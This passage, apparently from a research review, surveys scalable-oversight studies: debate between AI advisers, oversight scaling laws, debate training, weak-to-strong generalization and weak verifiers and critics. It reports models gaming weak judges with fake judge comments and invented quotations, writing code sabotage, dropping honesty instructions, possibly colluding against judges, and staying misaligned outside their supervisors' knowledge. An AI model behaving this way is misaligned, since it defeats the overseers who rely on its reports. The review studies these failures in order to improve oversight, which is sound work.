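Whether a pair gained depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked what the critic said. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs gained. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge at judging solutions. The judge also summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. It worked through the problem itself in at most 31 percent of its correct verdicts when there was a critic, compared with at least 67 percent when there was none.

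In the three successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore shows that debate passed almost all of the strong model's knowledge on to the judge, but didn't produce verdicts much better than the strong model's. An overseer who trusted the critic could have asked it for its verdict instead. The critics were also free to say what they thought, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a critic tries to deceive the judge.

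Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals changed very few verdicts. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a weak judge needs a long exchange to settle a hard question. These judges seem to have benefited from having a specific objection to check, such as an input that makes a program fail, rather than from watching the dispute narrow step by step.

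Errors in the answer key can hide the benefit of debate, because a judge persuaded by a good argument for the correct answer is marked wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update on this work, reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong. The researchers abandoned three datasets for that reason and corrected the labels in another.

### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models such as GPT-4o play four games, with each model taking both roles. They then gave every model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is E<sub>H</sub>, the overseer should win with probability

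*1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)*

They compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which is based on how often people prefer its answers to another model's. A 400-point gap in general rating means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight across such a gap using a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The researchers chose the number of steps that worked best. Every step had to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72 percent of the time would both succeed about 52 percent of the time.

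| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate has the highest rate, but the games start from different levels of difficulty. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time in a single step, which is close to debate's rate of 51.7 percent.

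More capable models were better judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges were no more likely to be wrong when the debaters were more capable, which Engels and colleagues expected, because one debater always defends the truth and improves along with its opponent. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's success rose faster with ability than the overseer's, mainly because stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked. Sabotage that worked was no harder to detect when a stronger model wrote it.

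The debate result assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The Wargames figure is also hard to apply to real systems, because one model played an escaping AI and another decided whether it had escaped.

A very weak judge may find two opposing arguments harder to use than a single agreed one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, tried to settle their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this format than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. But the format gives up debate's main safeguard, because nobody has an incentive to expose an error that both advisers are willing to accept.

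### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often have firm beliefs about public questions, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, who have no stake in the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can still help such judges. People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or only one adviser. A later version added claims about climate change. In the COVID-19 study, debate improved the judgments of people with mainstream views by 15.2 points, but those of sceptics, who needed more help, by only 4.7 points. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time, and the human judges 70.1 percent.

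*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on less familiar subjects. Each read about one of ten scientific or technological developments, and about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither trained to debate, argued over a more specific claim in three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, while consultancy left it at roughly 50 percent.

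That is a real improvement, but the judges started below chance, partly because of how the researchers had mixed the judges' beliefs. Only about 90 people judged debates in this condition, so the final score of 57.6 percent could still be the result of guessing. Judges who were confident after the debate were more reliable, and 74 percent of those who were at least 75 percent sure were right.

The researchers also combined human judges' answers into small groups. Individually, these judges were right about 61 percent of the time after the debate. A vote weighted by confidence raised this to 65.3 percent, the best result for people in the study. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

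Results for model judges varied more. Among those not instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The title's contrast between people and models therefore oversimplifies the results a little. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate and more chances to be persuaded out of a right answer.

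Shared mistakes limited panels of model judges. In this part of the study, the researchers told some judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not clearly improve accuracy. After discussing a debate, members' accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

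*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports how often judges in the minority changed their answers. In the panels of seven copies, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one only 8.6 percent of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, respectively. Different models may find different arguments convincing, which would give a correct minority a better chance of persuading the other judges.

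### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Developers would reward models for winning debates, in the hope that honest argument is the easiest way to win. Such training could make judges more accurate if the honest debater gets better at exposing lies, but it could also make both debaters better at exploiting the judge.

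*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the optimistic view. The researchers trained a version of the open model Llama by having it debate itself about stories the judge couldn't see, and judge accuracy rose by about four points. They also compared one-turn debates with pairs of consultants. These formats were identical, since in both the judge read two separate speeches for opposite answers. Speeches from the model trained to debate still led to better verdicts than the consultants' speeches, which suggests that it had learned to argue more usefully.

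Older models may have made debate look better than it is, because they were bad at lying. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, researchers wanted people who couldn't program to judge debates about what some code would output. They dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they argued for what they believed. Yet in direct comparisons, judges tended to rate arguments that went against the model's beliefs higher in quality. If models are bad at lying because they have had little practice, training could well remove that handicap.

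Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge marked the answer correct. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge itself was not trained and did not have the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on.

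| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge solving problems alone | 66.7% |
| Trained to convince the judge, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Trained with a critic, at its peak | 74.7% |
| Trained on the right answers, at its peak | 77.3% |

Both models trained with the weak judge became better at mathematics than the judge. The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, closing 45 percent of the gap to a model trained on the right answers. It mattered more after the peak. Without a critic, the model then learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained fake comments written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability could be very useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

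But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words or fewer. They think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The researchers told the critic to admit when a solution was right, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end.

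The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solutions it was attacking. When the solver could reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic. So an extra round can help when the judge is weak, even if the debaters behave badly in it.

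Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. A developer who only wants better solutions might accept a dishonest critic, but an overseer who relies on the judge's verdicts could not.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* investigated the source of the benefit without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, and the researchers favoured those rated highest by a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B. On programming and formal mathematics, this lowered accuracy because the judge preferred solutions that merely looked good. Adding a critic largely fixed the problem. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, though the test was too noisy to rule out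 a small one.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* supports the same conclusion with a toy experiment. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from four of the 36 squares in a picture. It was right 60.6 percent of the time on random squares, while a classifier that saw the whole picture scored 99.2 percent. With a fixed judge, a single adviser choosing the squares did more harm the more strongly it was optimized to win, and adding an opponent prevented this. But debate never did much better than combining the judge's verdicts on many random sets of squares. A judge trained to allow for how the squares had been chosen scored 95.8 percent with one adviser and 92.3 percent with a two-turn debate.

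In these experiments, the main benefit of an opponent is that it stops a strong model from exploiting the judge, which is a more modest benefit than theory predicts. The evidence for optimism about debate is better than it was in 2022, but it comes from tasks with answer keys and from debaters that researchers constrained. Arcadia Alignment worries that models will become convincing faster than accurate on questions whose answers are hard to verify, and none of these experiments rules that out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

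Kenton and colleagues also tested a critic's ability to identify correct solutions separately from its ability to convince the judge. They gave the critic the right answers during training and rewarded it either for classifying solutions correctly or for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

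## Experiments in which weaker models supervise or check a stronger one

In the debate-training experiment with competition mathematics, the trained model became better than the judge that graded it. The same can happen without debate. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model (the teacher) answers a set of questions, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model (the student) trains on those answers. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher.

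Such a result may show only that the strong model improved, or that several weak teachers produce better labels than one. To show that a weak group can outperform a strong model, an experiment has to compare the answers the group gives or selects with the strong model's answers, and few experiments do this.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI. Small models stood in for human overseers, and models up to GPT-4 stood in for a future AI more capable than people. For each task, the researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They trained a large model on those labels, and trained the same large model separately on correct labels to see what it could achieve with perfect supervision. The share of the performance gap recovered is

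*(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)*

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75 percent, and the same large model trained on correct labels scores 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90 percent.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in ability. It was only about 10 percent when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This last result is discouraging because that task was the closest of the three to real oversight, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

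A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the knowledge the task requires, and the teacher's labels mainly show which knowledge to use. For example, if a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative but mislabels sarcastic ones, a student that can recognize sarcasm may learn to separate positive from negative reviews more easily than it learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

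With enough training, though, the student also starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct answers to test against.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. The method helps only if the strong model tends to be right when it is confident, and an overseer may have no way to check that.

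These experiments may also have been too easy. GPT-4's training data included much text by people who could do the tasks well, but a future model may have no examples of superhuman performance to learn from. It may also be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

### Adding more weak teachers

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the single teacher with a team of up to five, all trained from the same small model. Each new member concentrates on the tokens that earlier members got wrong. The team combines its members' probabilities to choose each token of an answer, so members can correct each other partway through.

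More accurate members get more weight. If ε is a member's error rate, with extra emphasis on the tokens that earlier members got wrong, and ε<sub>0</sub> is the error rate of the small model before this training, then

*weight = ln((1 − ε) / ε) − ln((1 − ε<sub>0</sub>) / ε<sub>0</sub>)*

The first term is the best weight for independent voters, as given in the section on mathematics. The second term sets a member's weight to zero if that member is no better than the original model.

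The table shows results, in percent correct, for teachers with 3 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. The teachers trained on questions like those in the test in the first three rows, and on easier ones in the last three. The last column shows the 7B model trained only on the correct answers that the teachers had learned from.

| Test | One 3B teacher | 3B team | 7B taught by one | 7B taught by team | 7B with correct labels | 7B with teachers' data |
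|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 83.5 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 62.9 |
| ARC, harder | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 | 45.4 |
| Quartz, harder | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| Math-MC, harder | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 49.0 |

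The team beat a single teacher by 1 to 4 points on every test, and its students gained about as much. On familiar kinds of questions, those students came within a point of the model trained on correct labels, but on harder questions they fell 1.2 to 4.5 points short.

The team always scored lower than the student it had taught, but it beat the 7B model in the last column on all three familiar tests, by 1 to 1.7 points. Several weak models therefore outperformed a stronger one that had learned from the same answers, although a team of three or more has more parameters in total than the 7B model. The advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar questions. Across six such tests, including three not shown here, the team beat the 7B model on two and lost to it on four, once by 12 points.

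Choosing labels carefully may help more than adding a second teacher. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a weak teacher's internal activity, which of the teacher's labels were right. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be right. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the same number of labels, using average accuracy on five sets of general-knowledge questions.

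| Labels used for training | Qwen3-14B student | OLMo2-13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Random choice of one teacher's labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agreed | 85.1% | 76.7% |
| One teacher's most trusted labels | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

Agreement between two teachers helped one student and slightly hurt the other. The network's choices did about as well as correct labels, but the network has to learn from related questions with known answers. The teachers were also far weaker than their students (the Qwen teacher scored 52.6 percent and the OLMo teacher 43.1 percent), so here too only the students improved.

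In another experiment on chess puzzles, each student model then taught a larger one. The final 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2 percent of the puzzles, compared with 44.1 percent when the smallest model taught it directly and 40.0 percent when it trained on an equal number of correct labels. This supports the hope behind amplification that small gains can build on each other. However, the method needed many solved puzzles to train the networks that chose the labels.

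### Teachers on unfamiliar material

In practice, overseers may have to label material unlike anything they have learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this by having a weak image classifier trained on ordinary photographs label distorted ones, then training a strong model on those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the strong model did worse than the weak one.

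Weak teachers also differed more from each other on unfamiliar material, so it mattered more which ones the student followed. The researchers therefore let the student adjust each teacher's weight during training. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even though it had no correct labels.

This is useful for classifying photographs but riskier for oversight, because the model being supervised decides which supervisors to follow. Jeon and colleagues note that a student may favour whichever teacher most resembles its own early predictions. They try to prevent this by starting training with examples on which all the teachers agree, but this does not protect against mistakes that all the teachers share.

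### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a teacher's value depends on which of its errors the student can reproduce, so choosing the most accurate teacher can be a mistake.

Suppose the right answers lie on a straight line, and the student can only fit straight lines. One teacher's labels swing widely above and below the true line in a regular pattern. A second teacher's labels are closer to the truth on average but follow a line with the wrong slope. With enough labels, the first teacher's swings cancel out and its student finds the true line, while the second teacher's student copies the wrong slope even though its teacher is more accurate.

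For a student that always finds the closest fit it can represent, the squared errors split neatly:

*teacher's error = inherited part + discarded part*

*student's error = F + inherited part*

Here F is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student therefore beats its teacher exactly when the part of the teacher's error it discards is larger than F. In one of Li and Cai's examples, teachers with the same average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. This would happen, for instance, if F were 2 and the teacher's error split into parts of 4 and 1. The student's error would be 3 if it inherited the smaller part and 6 if it inherited the larger.

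By the same reasoning, adding a teacher helps if the errors the student would inherit from it are different enough from those it already inherits from the best mix of the other teachers. A rather inaccurate teacher can therefore help, while an accurate one may add nothing. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that gains were larger when the student and supervisor had initially made different mistakes.

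Without any correct labels, a developer can't always tell which teachers to trust. Li and Cai describe two situations in which each of two teachers gives the same labels both times, but the correct labels differ. The best mix gives the first teacher five eighths of the weight in one situation and three eighths in the other. Comparing the teachers can't determine the best weights because it shows only where they differ, and they may share an error. The developer therefore needs some correct labels to choose the weights, but how many depends on the number of unresolved differences between teachers, not on the size of the student.

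These results hold for linear students, such as a model in which developers retrain only the final layer. They don't cover retraining a whole language model, so they are better evidence that accuracy can mislead than of how often it does.

### Many imperfect checkers

Weak overseers can also choose among a strong model's answers without changing the model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Weaver that does this. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question and 33 other models checked them. Some judged whether an answer was right, and others were reward models, which score answers by how well they match human preferences.

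Weaver gives more weight to accurate verifiers, and it estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree. Let q be the share of answers that are right, a<sub>i</sub> the chance that verifier i accepts a right answer, and b<sub>i</sub> the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If verifiers err independently, then for any two of them

*chance that both accept = q × a<sub>1</sub> × a<sub>2</sub> + (1 − q) × b<sub>1</sub> × b<sub>2</sub>*

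With 33 verifiers there are 66 unknown values of a and b but 528 pairs, so Weaver can search for the values that best fit all the pairs. Verifiers that share mistakes will agree more often than the formula predicts, so their estimated accuracy may be too high. Weaver also uses correct answers to about five to ten questions to estimate q and to set the score at which each verifier counts as accepting an answer. It drops some verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything.

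The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Answers from | How the final answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | First answer | 68.4% |
| Llama 70B | Majority of 100 | 72.2% |
| Llama 70B | Weaver, verifiers up to 72B | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | First answer | 86.7% |
| Llama 8B | Majority of 100 | 57.2% |
| Llama 8B | Weaver, verifiers up to 8B | 70.0% |

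With the larger models, Weaver did far better than a plain vote and slightly better than o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model from early 2025. But o3-mini gave only one answer per question, and some of the verifiers were as large as the model they were checking. The result shows that a group of models can match a stronger model outside the group if the group gets many more attempts, but not that it can do this when the verifiers are weaker than the model they check.

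The last row is a better test of weak overseers because every model in the group was small. With vastly more attempts, the group scored only 1.6 points higher than a single answer from the 70B model, and did better on three of the four benchmarks. It didn't beat the 70B model's majority vote.

The nine-judge panel described earlier gained little from weighting its members. Weaver probably gained more because its verifiers varied so much in quality that ignoring the bad ones helped. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues kept every verifier in the 70B system, average accuracy fell to 79.4 percent. When they had no correct answers to set the thresholds, it was 79.0 percent. Both figures are still well above the accuracy of the plain vote.

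The benchmarks also favoured a system that selects answers. Three of the four were multiple choice, and even the 8B model's 100 attempts included at least one right answer 97.4 percent of the time. On a set of difficult competition problems, right answers were much rarer and Weaver had trouble finding them.

### Weak critics

Criticism may suit a weak overseer better than verification, because a critic only has to find something wrong with an answer, not decide whether all of it is right. Someone who couldn't prove a theorem may still notice that a proof divides by a number that could be zero. They can point out this flaw without knowing how to repair it, and the strong model may be able to do the repair. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak model can help even without identifying a specific flaw, by pointing in a useful direction, for example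 with a comment that a condition seems to be missing.

Criticism also suits groups because only one member has to notice a flaw, as with readers checking a proof. But false alarms add up too. If five critics each independently object to 10 percent of sound answers, about 41 percent of those answers will receive at least one objection. The group therefore needs a way to dismiss bad objections.

Jin and colleagues had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. They tested one critic at a time, so their results are not direct evidence about groups. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. On GPQA's science questions, it rose from 50.5 to 52.0 percent. In competition mathematics, a critic that scored 40 percent on its own helped a stronger model improve from 71.7 to 75.0 percent, a gain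 of two problems out of 60.

The researchers didn't test the strong model revising its answers without a critique, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. They did test deliberately bad critiques, where possible choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 final answers was right.

| Test | No revision | Bad critiques | Ordinary weak critiques |
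|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| GPQA | 83.8% | 83.3% | 90.4% |

On IFEval, results improved substantially even after bad critiques, so revising seems to have mattered more than what the critic wrote. On GPQA, bad critiques did not help, which suggests that their content mattered there.

The researchers also trained strong models to answer as if they had already received a critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7. On a set of 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent and then fell back to 39.3 by the end of training. The training used only critiques that had led to a correct revision, so it relied on an answer key as well as the weak critic.

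A critic can also miss problems outside its knowledge. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved as their weak supervisors wanted on subjects the supervisors knew, but remained misaligned on subjects the supervisors didn't know.
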